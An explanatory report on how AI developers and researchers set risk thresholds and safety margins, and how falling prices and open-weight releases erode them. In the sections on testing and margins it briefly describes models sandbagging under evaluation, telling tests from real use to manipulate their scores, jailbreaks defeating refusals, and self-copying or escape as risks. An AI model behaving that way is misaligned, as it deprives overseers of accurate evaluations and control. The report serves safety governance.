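# Safety margins in AI risk thresholds as capabilities become cheaper and more accessible

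## What a risk threshold for an AI model is

A risk threshold for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or government will accept from it. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, publish their limits in safety frameworks, which list the dangers the company watches for, the tests it runs and the steps it will take when a test gives a bad result. The frameworks cover a few severe dangers, mainly chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control.

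A company sets a threshold using the evidence available at the time and may not review it for months. Meanwhile, the technology becomes cheaper, more accessible, and easier to use, so more people can misuse the model even though its capabilities have not changed. Even a threshold that was set correctly may therefore fail to protect the public within months. One remedy is to act at a level well below the one at which the risk becomes intolerable. The distance between those two levels is the safety margin.

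### Risk, and when it becomes intolerable

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley, defines risk by how likely a harmful event is and how severe the harm would be. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a model gives each of 100 would-be attackers a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of carrying out an attack that kills 1,000 people, the chance of an attack in any year is about 1 in 1,000 and the expected toll is one death a year. If the model then becomes cheap enough for 10,000 people to try, the chance of an attack rises to nearly 1 in 10 and the expected toll to about 100 deaths a year, even though the model's capabilities and the severity of a single attack have not changed.

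How bad an outcome must be to count as severe is a matter of choice, and the choices differ. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The economic bar is roughly ten times lower, at tens of billions, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

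Intolerable risk is risk of severe harm that someone has judged unacceptable unless the developer adequately reduces it. Raman and colleagues include inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in a society's values, as well as threats to public safety and human rights, whereas the company frameworks concentrate on sudden catastrophes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

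### Three ways to write the limit

The most direct way to set a threshold is to state how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Aviation regulators already do this by setting a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

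A capability threshold is a limit on something the model can do, used as a proxy for the risk. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is typical. A model crosses it when it can give novices, meaning people with a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This definition involves three concepts that recur in the field. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The baseline is the situation used for comparison, here the tools of 2021. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to what exists without it.

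A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set one at 10^26. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds the limit, and models trained with more computation have so far tended to be more capable. But better algorithms let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computation, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains. A compute threshold can therefore miss small, harmful models while giving evaluators too many large, harmless ones to test. The Forum recommends it as a first filter at best.

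Companies have mostly settled on capability thresholds, for a practical reason. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, because limits exist to prevent harm and a capability matters only so far as it leads to harm. But a company cannot use a risk threshold if it cannot estimate the risk. Frontier AI lacks aviation's decades of failure data and well-understood failure modes. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range. An estimate of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, for example, cannot show whether the risk exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000. It is also hard to establish whether a model can walk a novice through a laboratory protocol, but testers can at least set up the experiment.

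Koessler and colleagues therefore proposed that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Companies have adopted the last step far more readily than the first. In most frameworks, the company's risk tolerance is only implicit in where it sets the capability thresholds, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much risk it was prepared to accept.

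A capability threshold works as a stand-in for risk only while the link between the capability and the harm stays roughly the same, and falling prices can change that link. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability thresholds used alone may miss facts about how people use a system after its release. Price and ease of access are such facts. "Can help a novice make a known pathogen" describes the same capability whether ten people can run the model or ten million. OpenAI considers cost when it decides which dangers to track, but its High threshold for biology doesn't mention price. One of its criteria for tracking a danger is that nobody could already bring about the outcome with existing tools at that scale, with that kind of attacker or "for that cost".

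### The Seoul commitments

The phrase "intolerable risk" became common in large part because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In the text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to set out thresholds at which "severe risks posed by a model or system ...".

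The promise concerns the risk that remains after mitigation. A mitigation is any measure that reduces risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use or restricting who has access. A company can therefore build a model with a dangerous capability and still keep its promise, provided the safeguards work. The signatories also agreed to monitor how close a model is to breaching a threshold. A developer can do this with an early-warning trigger, a test result set below the threshold that obliges it to act before the model reaches the threshold. The companies committed "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep its risk below the threshold.

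The companies left much else to their own discretion. A threshold may be based on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone can assess whether it has been breached. The text contains no numbers or penalties. Companies may later change their approach if they publicly explain why.

Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined by 7 February 2025, MLex (2025) reported. When METR compiled its list of *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in late 2025, six of the twenty signatories had not published the safety framework they had promised: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind. At Seoul, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government. The companies' commitments were voluntary,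 but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

### From a test to a decision

Before testing a model, a developer has to decide which capabilities to look for. It does this by threat modelling, which means tracing how a particular kind of attacker might use a model's help to cause a severe outcome and identifying the capabilities the attack depends on. In one of Meta's scenarios, which ends in a biological weapon, that capability is PhD-level proficiency in biology.

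Developers can test, or evaluate, a model with benchmarks or red teaming. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and a developer can run them quickly on every new model. In red teaming, experts probe the model interactively, which takes far more labour but gives a more accurate picture. Raman and colleagues describe running a benchmark first, then red teaming if the score suggests the model could be dangerous.

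Either kind of test can make a model look safer than it is. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do, and too little effort gives a misleadingly low score. After release, users may fine-tune the model (train it further on material of their choice) or connect it to other software, and these post-training enhancements can expose abilities that the original test missed. A model may also sandbag, performing worse under evaluation than in real use. OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or else assume a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR found a commitment to full elicitation in only seven of the twelve policies. Magic and xAI had capability thresholds but no such commitment.

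The developer then compares the result with the limit, and the answer may not be a clear yes or no. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity. "Critical" is the upper of the two capability levels in OpenAI's framework. The company based this conclusion on evaluations and expert assessments. After more than three weeks and further testing, it judged in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, in many well-defended systems and without a human directing each step.

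Crossing a capability threshold does not by itself forbid anything. The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds in sequence. The first is a capability that could enable extreme harm. Once a model has it, the developer applies the second by asking whether the model, with its safeguards, is acceptable to release or train further. Koessler and colleagues describe this stage as a loop in which the developer estimates the risk, compares it with the limit, and, if the risk is too high, adds safeguards and estimates it again.

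If safeguards remain inadequate, the developer is supposed to halt deployment or development. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Restricting access is a milder measure. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers after also rating the model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

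The company that wants to release a model usually also tests it and interprets the results. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from the University of Oxford, lists this conflict of interest among the main difficulties with thresholds, because companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below them. To address this, it proposes thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce.

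### Reviews, and models that no review can reach

A recalibration is a review in which a company resets a threshold, its margin or its tests in light of new evidence. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has the company review the dangers it tracks "periodically" or when it learns something significant, but gives no date. In practice, an event may prompt the review. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after Astra had neared the Critical threshold.

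Recalibrating a threshold can only help with models that the developer still controls. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or switch the model off within hours. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers that make it work. Once copies are out, the developer cannot monitor them or take them back, and people can fine-tune them cheaply. The company may tighten its threshold at the next review, but the model it released under the old threshold stays in circulation. The safety margin for an open-weight model therefore has to last as long as people find the model useful, which is much longer than the gap between two reviews.

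Raman and colleagues asked for margins of safety for "increasing affordability, access, and expertise", sufficient to keep a threshold safe "between calibrations". That request doesn't specify how fast each of the three is increasing, how to measure the added risk, or how wide a margin would be enough.

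## The safety margin and the Berkeley proposal for setting it

A developer's safety margin is the distance between the level at which it must act and the level at which the risk becomes intolerable. The developer can measure this margin in points on a test. For example, evaluators might score how well people plan an attack with a model's help, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the risk becomes intolerable at 90 and the developer must act at 60, the margin is 30 points.

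Developers can also measure the distance in months or in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that allows for improvements in algorithms. They currently set margins in these units, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. The developer then picks a test result that would show the model to be that far from the dangerous capability. A test set only at the dangerous level gives no advance warning, so *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises developers to also test within a margin of that level.

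### What the margin has to cover

A developer may need a margin because it has misjudged the risk, its safeguards may fail, or conditions will change before the next review.

Misjudgement is likely, and Raman and colleagues give uncertain estimates and imperfect elicitation as reasons to set thresholds "at highly conservative levels". A model that scores 55 in a test may have a true score of 65 if the testers recruited too few participants or put too little effort into elicitation. Better testing reduces this part of the margin. If the range of uncertainty around a result reaches the threshold, Raman and colleagues would have the developer repeat the study with more people. They also follow Koessler and colleagues in asking for a stricter threshold from a developer that has analysed fewer ways harm could occur.

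No safety margin is large enough to cover the error if a model can manipulate its own score. Raman and colleagues propose treating a model as an intolerable risk once it can tell a test from real use 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, unless there is strong evidence that its goals match its developers' intentions. But they concede that a model able to tell the difference might answer at random anyway, and would then keep scoring 50% however capable it became.

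Safeguards can fail all at once. Suppose novices score 30 without a model and 60 with it, and training the model to refuse dangerous requests lowers the 60 to 35. If the limit is 55, the developer has a margin of 20 points. If somebody then publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals, novices can score 60 the same day, which puts the model 5 points over the limit.

Falling prices and wider access usually reduce the margin more gradually. The part of the margin reserved for them is untouched on the day of a review and has to last until the next one. A developer can't use the same points for two purposes. If it needs 10 of its 30 points to allow for measurement error, only 20 remain to cover a broken safeguard and everything that changes before the next review.

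### Minimal, substantial and severe increases in risk

Raman and colleagues grade the increase in risk that a model causes as minimal, substantial or severe. A minimal increase is detectable with a careful test but not necessarily intolerable. Their example is a 10% rise on a single measure, such as accuracy. They define a substantial increase only as one "greater than detectable". An increase is severe when the model brings a non-expert to the level of a human expert.

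The Berkeley proposal sets the limit at "substantial" to leave some room before "severe". It doesn't set the limit lower, at any effect a test can detect, partly because a developer that had to stop there would have a reason not to look for effects. A large enough study can also find a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter. Under the proposal, the developer would instead respond to a small uplift by testing more widely and investing in safeguards early.

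The Berkeley proposal applies the same idea to other dangers, with less precision. If the line nobody should cross is a model's ability to copy itself, the proposal recommends setting the threshold "several levels prior" to it, without defining the levels. It also suggests drawing a firm line earlier for biological and similar weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences take longer and cost more to build than software patches.

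The names of the grades are hard to interpret without figures. In its evaluation report for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic set a Yellow Line at a 25% rise in accuracy and a Red Line at the point where a non-expert matches an expert. Raman and colleagues classify the Yellow Line as substantial and the Red Line as severe. They take Anthropic's description of the Red Line as a "substantial lowering of barriers" as a sign that the company would accept more risk than they recommend.

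Raman and colleagues aren't quite consistent about where risk becomes intolerable. In a footnote, they place substantial increases at a "critical" level, clearly below intolerable risk, but in their case study on weapons, they call a model that substantially lowers the barriers to an attack an intolerable risk. The most workable reading is that "substantial" marks the point at which developers must act as though the risk were already intolerable, and "severe" marks the outcome they must avoid. The safety margin is then the distance between the two.

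### The rules for weapons of mass destruction

The most detailed rules in the proposal concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They rely on uplift studies, in which some participants plan an attack using the internet and a model while others have only the internet, and experts grade the plans. Raman and colleagues would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it does any of the following at any relevant stage of an attack:

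- It raises the probability that an attacker who tries will succeed by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Where the test measures people against human experts, it takes non-experts at least halfway to the expert level, provided that this is a rise of at least 10 points.

The "25%" refers to an absolute rise of 25 percentage points. A success rate that rises from 20% to 45% meets the rule, but a rise from 20% to 25% does not, even though it is a 25% relative increase.

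Suppose novices score 30 on their own and experts score 90. Under the 25-point rule, the limit is 30 plus 25, or 55. Under the halfway rule, it is 60, because half of the 60-point gap is 30, which is above the 10-point minimum. If both rules apply to the test, the developer must act at 55. Novices would match experts at 90, so the margin is 35 points under the 25-point rule and 30 under the halfway rule.

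The margin can be much narrower with other scores. The table below uses invented scores and measures the margin from the lower limit, on the assumption that both rules apply.

| Novices | Experts | Limit, 25-point rule | Limit, halfway rule | Margin below expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 55 | 60 | 35 |
| 30 | 60 | 55 | 45 | 15 |
| 70 | 90 | 95 | 80 | 10 |
| 60 | 72 | 85 | 70 | 2 |

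The 25-point rule gives the lower limit when novices and experts are more than 50 points apart, and the halfway rule does when they are closer. On tasks that novices already do well, the 25-point rule can put the limit above the expert level, where it offers no protection. In the last row, half the gap is only 6 points, so the 10-point minimum raises the halfway limit from 66 to 70. The minimum keeps developers from having to act on trivial effects, but on a task like this it uses up most of the margin.

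At least one recent model may have passed the 25-point limit. An outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, headed *Section 2*, gives average scores from a virology trial of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for participants who used the model in its most autonomous set-up. That is a rise of 41 points on a 100-point scale. Raman and colleagues accept other scales if evaluators can convert them into a rough percentage of progress towards a workable attack plan. A virology score may not measure that progress, so the rise may not break the rule.

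### Open-weight models and unreliable safeguards

Raman and colleagues want particular care with open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw them. They advise staying "well below" the human expert level and give halfway as an example, but they give no separate figure for open weights. The weapons rules cover every foundation model, so in the worked example an open-weight model has the same limit of 55 or 60 as one that runs only on its developer's servers. If halfway is prudent for models that developers can withdraw, their argument implies a lower limit for open-weight models.

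The Berkeley proposal would also set some thresholds without giving any credit for safeguards, on the grounds that people can get round virtually all guardrails with jailbreaks or undo them by fine-tuning, "at least at this point in time". In the earlier example, the developer would have to act because novices score 60 with an unguarded model, even though refusals hold the score at 35. Testers therefore need access to a version of the model that doesn't require jailbreaking. These thresholds are stricter than the Seoul commitments, which allow a company to release a dangerous model if it has adequately reduced the risk.

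A developer might object that such a threshold applies equally to a model sold to anyone and one available only to a few vetted laboratories. It also gives companies less reason to improve their safeguards, since no improvement would bring the model back under the limit. Raman and colleagues can reply that they would apply the rule only to some thresholds and that they want thresholds to change once mitigation becomes robust. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) makes the milder claim that safeguards are often too weak to be the sole line of defence. The objection is weak for open-weight models, because any user can remove their safeguards, but stronger for a model on the company's own servers, where staff can watch for jailbreaks and fix the weaknesses they exploit.

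### Absolute and relative increases

Suppose that a novice's chance of carrying out an attack is 0.1% without a model and 2% with it. The chance is twenty times as high, but it has risen by only 1.9 points, far less than 25. The halfway rule wouldn't catch this case either. If experts succeed 3% of the time, the model closes about two-thirds of the gap between novices and experts, but the rise is below the 10-point minimum.

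An absolute measure is still the right one for counting extra attacks. Over 1,000 attempts, a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 2% adds 19 successes, while a rise from 50% to 75% adds 250. Under a purely relative limit, the first rise would count as far worse, because the rate goes up twentyfold rather than one and a half times. A rise from one in a million to twenty in a million would count as just as bad as the rise from 0.1% to 2%. Koessler and colleagues also state their template for a risk threshold in percentage points.

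The weakness is the size of the figure. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. A model that raised their chance of success by 24 percentage points would stay within the rule and add more than two successful attacks a year. Even a rise of 1.9 points would add about one every five years, and few governments would tolerate either increase.

The best reply is that the rules apply to "any relevant CBRN attack stage". An attacker may have to acquire a pathogen, grow it and spread it, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. The overall chance can therefore rise only slightly even when the chance at one stage rises a lot. Suppose an attacker has a 4% chance of getting through the hardest stage and a 2.5% chance of getting through all the others, which makes 0.1% overall. If the model raises the chance at the hardest stage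 to 80%, the overall chance rises only to 2%, but the rise at that stage is 76 points, three times the limit.

Testing stage by stage catches some dangerous cases that an overall success rate would miss, but only when the model's help is concentrated and large. If an attack has four equally hard stages, the same twentyfold increase in overall success takes each stage from about 18% to about 38%, which is less than the 25-point rise the rule requires. The rise at each stage never exceeds 21 points, however many equal stages the attack is split into. The rule would also miss a model that raised the success rate at one stage from 1% to 20%.

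Raman and colleagues could add that an uplift study with a few dozen participants can't distinguish a 0.1% success rate from a 2% one, so chance would mostly determine whether a result exceeded a relative limit at that level. They do want developers to follow up small uplifts with further testing, which might reveal the danger in another way.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that a few companies have nevertheless written relative limits. One condition in the AI developer Magic's cyber threshold is a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested a high risk rating for a model that more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed that limit, for reasons Jackson and colleagues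 describe as unknown. A developer could also combine the two kinds of limit by acting on either a 25-point rise or a tenfold rise that reaches some minimum probability. That would catch the rise from 0.1% to 2% but not the one-in-a-million case. The developer would still need a way to measure such small probabilities.

### Where the figures come from

Raman and colleagues offer little support for their numbers. They match the 25% to Anthropic's Yellow Line and justify the halfway point by saying it leaves some margin below the expert level. Their only support for the 10% minimum is a footnote that gives a 10% rise as an example of a detectable but less than significant effect. They call the rules illustrative and the comparison with Anthropic provisional. They don't calculate how many more attacks a 25-point rise would cause, or explain why 25 is a better choice than 15.

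It is also awkward that Newman and colleagues take their main figure from a company, since they argue that companies should not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough". In their defence, they set the limit at Anthropic's lower line, which Anthropic may have intended only as a warning. The only support for that reading is one reader's guess, in response to *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, that the Yellow Line was a safety buffer set at least six times lower in effective compute than the Red Line.

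A plan that is 25 points more accurate may raise an attacker's chance of success by far less than 25 points. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its brief on biosafety thresholds that better information may not be enough to create a biological threat, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. Using the same 25-point figure for plan accuracy and success rates could therefore make the rule too strict for plans and too lax for success rates.

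Raman and colleagues concede that a novice's access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the chance of using it successfully were near zero. But nobody can estimate that chance reliably, so they prefer to set the limit conservatively. Existing estimates show the difficulty. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, calculated that accidental laboratory releases could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and critics disputed the many assumptions behind even that wide range.

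Their broader defence is that thresholds should be "good, not perfect". Evidence is scarce, and a developer that waits for a well-founded figure has no limit in the meantime, even though the harm could be devastating. The wait could be long. According to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, it was still unclear in 2025 which specific thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc without thresholds defined in advance. For a similar reason, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends that experts agree on the threshold while they design the test, before there are results to dispute.

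A rough number is also easier to apply consistently than the wording in many company thresholds, because two evaluators with the same scores will agree on whether a rise exceeds 25 points. Jackson and colleagues criticise qualifiers such as "meaningful" and "material", which readers can interpret differently and whose meaning may shift as models improve.

These are good reasons to adopt a provisional figure, but they don't favour 25 over any other. If developers should err on the side of safety, as the authors say, the figure ought to be lower for attacks that almost never succeed today.

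### Cost and access

The weapons rules don't account for price or the number of people who can use a model, although Raman and colleagues ask for margins for both. Suppose a model raises novices' scores from 30 to 50, five points below the limit, and the cost of using it then falls by 90%. The score would still be 50, and the rules don't specify whether the developer should lower the limit to 54 or to 40, or bring the next review forward.

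Lowering the limit in proportion to the price would leave developers with a limit they would struggle to measure. If a tenfold fall in price led ten times as many people to attempt an attack, a rise one-tenth as large would cause the same number of extra successes, so the 25-point limit would become 2.5 points. That is well below the 10-point rise that the authors treat as merely detectable. The fall in price also might not produce ten times as many attackers, because money is only one of the things that hold people back.

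A developer can revise the margin when it starts to look too small. Under Google's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company "may" adjust its alert threshold, or test more often, if the rate of progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. This leaves the decision to Google, and a fall in price with no change in capability might not count as progress.

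Jackson and colleagues, a team that includes all five people who wrote the original proposal, have since offered a more systematic answer. They criticise thresholds that treat a model as risky above a fixed cut-off and safe below it, a criticism that also applies to the 25-point rule. They recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. An evaluator could link the price of a model to the share of would-be attackers who can use it, and that share to the likely number of successful attacks. In an invented example, 5% of 200 would-be attackers can afford the model and each of those has a 1% chance of success in a year, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year. If a price cut raises the share to 50%, the evaluator can calculate, without testing the model again, that the expected number rises to one a year.

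Such a network would include cost and access in the calculation, but someone has to supply the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues demonstrate the method on phishing, which is common enough to provide plenty of evidence. Attacks with biological weapons are very rare, so an evaluator would have to rely on expert judgement for most of the links, including the one between price and the number of attackers. Jackson and colleagues do not propose a definitive threshold, so a developer that adopted their method would still have to choose the acceptable level of risk and decide how large a fall in price its margin should withstand.

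## Why the same capability becomes riskier as it gets cheaper

After a developer has tested a model, its price can fall, access to it can widen, and the skill needed to use it can decrease. Each of these changes raises the risk in a different way.

### Affordability, access and expertise

A lower price lets more people use a model and lets each person use it more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding an exploitable flaw in a piece of software on each run, and an attacker can afford ten runs. The chance that at least one run succeeds is about 10%. If the price falls by 90%, the same money pays for 100 runs, and the chance rises to about 63%, although the model still succeeds in only 1% of runs. Extra runs help most when an attacker can easily check the results. An attacker can often test an exploit by running it, but someone with 100 candidate recipes for growing a pathogen might need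 months in a laboratory to find a good one.

Access depends on how a developer releases a model as well as on its price. The developer may restrict the model to a few vetted customers, sell it to the public through an API (an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model), or publish its parameters. A change in release can widen access from a few hundred organisations to everyone in a day, whereas prices usually fall over months.

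A novice may do much worse with a model than the skilled testers who set its best score, because the novice doesn't know which tools to connect or which answers to distrust. Suppose specialists score 60 on an attack-planning test with a model's help and novices score 35. If someone turns the specialists' set-up into a program anyone can install, novices may score 60 too, even though the best score hasn't changed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes the distance to causing harm as a ladder. Each attacker starts with some of the rungs, AI adds others, and the rest are still missing. An easier tool makes the most difference to attackers who start with few rungs.

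### A simple model of access

A rough formula brings these factors together:

Expected successes = people with access × share who try × chance of success

Suppose 1,000 people have access to a model, 1% of them try to carry out an attack in a given year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. That makes ten attempts and 0.2 expected successes a year, or one success every five years on average. If ten times as many people have access and nothing else changes, the expected number rises to two a year.

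| People with access | Attempts a year | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 20 | almost 100% |

A capability threshold limits only the last factor in the formula, the chance of success. If the developer must act once that chance reaches 5%, this model is below the threshold in every row of the table. A model just under the threshold would produce about 0.5 successes a year with 1,000 users and about 50 with 100,000. The threshold therefore limits total successes only if something else limits the number of attempts.

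Some of these attackers would have succeeded without the model, so not all of the successes count as marginal risk. If the chance of success without the model is 0.5%, the model accounts for 1.5 of the 2 percentage points, or 0.15 of the 0.2 expected successes. That figure also grows tenfold when ten times as many attackers have access.

Other regulators already consider how many people are exposed to a danger. Raman and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely the malfunction is to harm a patient, and how many patients are exposed. They also note that under the EU's AI Act, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

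The formula is only a starting point, because a price cut can change more than one factor. As the software example shows, cheaper runs can raise the chance of success, and people may be more willing to try something that looks likely to work. A tenfold increase in access could therefore raise the total more than tenfold, or less than tenfold if the new users are less dangerous than the old ones.

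### How fast prices are falling

Estimates of how quickly a given level of AI performance gets cheaper vary widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracked the price of the cheapest models that could match scores that leading models had achieved on six benchmarks. In data up to early 2025, the price of matching a score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, with a median of 50. GPT-4, for instance, cost $37.50 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $0.12 per million tokens, about 300 times less.

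When Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 onward, the median rate of price decline rose to 200 times a year. It warns that the fastest declines may not last, and that some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, which would make cheap models look more capable than they are.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell much more slowly for frontier models, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI compared prices per token instead, and excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use far more tokens. But token counts probably explain only part of the disagreement. As a check, Epoch AI estimated six trends in total running costs, and in the worst mismatch the running cost fell by a factor of 200 a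 year while the price per token fell by a factor of 400.

How quickly costs fall also depends on the type of task. *The Price of Progress* cites an estimate by Erol and colleagues that the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports even slower declines, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These figures describe what customers pay within each market tier. Because the models in each tier also improve, the figures understate how quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper.

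| What became cheaper | Source | Fall per year | Time to a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed benchmark score, per token (median) | Epoch AI | 50× | 7 months |
| A fixed benchmark score, per token (slowest trend) | Epoch AI | 9× | 13 months |
| A fixed benchmark score, cost of the test | Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10× | 12–17 months |
| A correct answer on AIME 2024 | Erol and colleagues | 3.2× | 2 years |
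| Tokens from an economy model | Du | 1.9× | 3.7 years |

None of these studies measured the price of a dangerous capability, so a developer has to assume that help with an attack gets cheaper at roughly the same rate as help with an exam question. Even at the slowest estimated rate, the price of a fixed level of performance would fall tenfold within two years.

How much a price cut matters also depends on the attack. Suppose the price of a dangerous capability fell as far as the price of matching GPT-4's science score, from $37.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. Someone who needed ten million tokens of advice on a biological weapon would pay $1.20 instead of $375, but $375 would have deterred few serious attackers. A cyberattack by a thousand AI agents using 100 million tokens each would cost $12,000 instead of $3.75 million, which far more people could afford. For biological weapons, the risk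 will probably increase more when people can run a capable model without anyone monitoring them.

### How soon people can download it

That change comes when an open-weight model catches up with the closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson reported for Epoch AI that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months, or about 7 points.

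Other measures give similar or longer lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail closed ones by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

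Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Edwards and Emberson's figure would give a lag of nearly eight months. But according to the same analysis, people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

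Open-weight models may lag the frontier by a different amount in dangerous capabilities than in general ability. Just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the model's bioweapons-related capability as an early sign of what widely available models would be able to do. About two months later, an open-weight model from Alibaba scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on Epoch AI's index of general ability (145.8 against 143.4), though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The index doesn't measure help with weapons, so this doesn't show that the Alibaba model was equally dangerous, but it suggests that a developer would be unwise to count on a lag of years.

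People also need hardware to run what they download, and the largest open models are too big for a home computer. In data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that performed as well as the world's best models had 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI noted that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

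A more recent forecast is slower. In a talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, which he called a conservative estimate. GPT-5.4, which GLM-5.2 matched, came out in March 2026, so the capability would take about 20 months to move from a company's servers to a home computer. This is one practitioner's guess, but it illustrates that a model becomes free to download well before most people can run it themselves. An attacker can rent the hardware in the meantime.

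### The access effect and the performance effect

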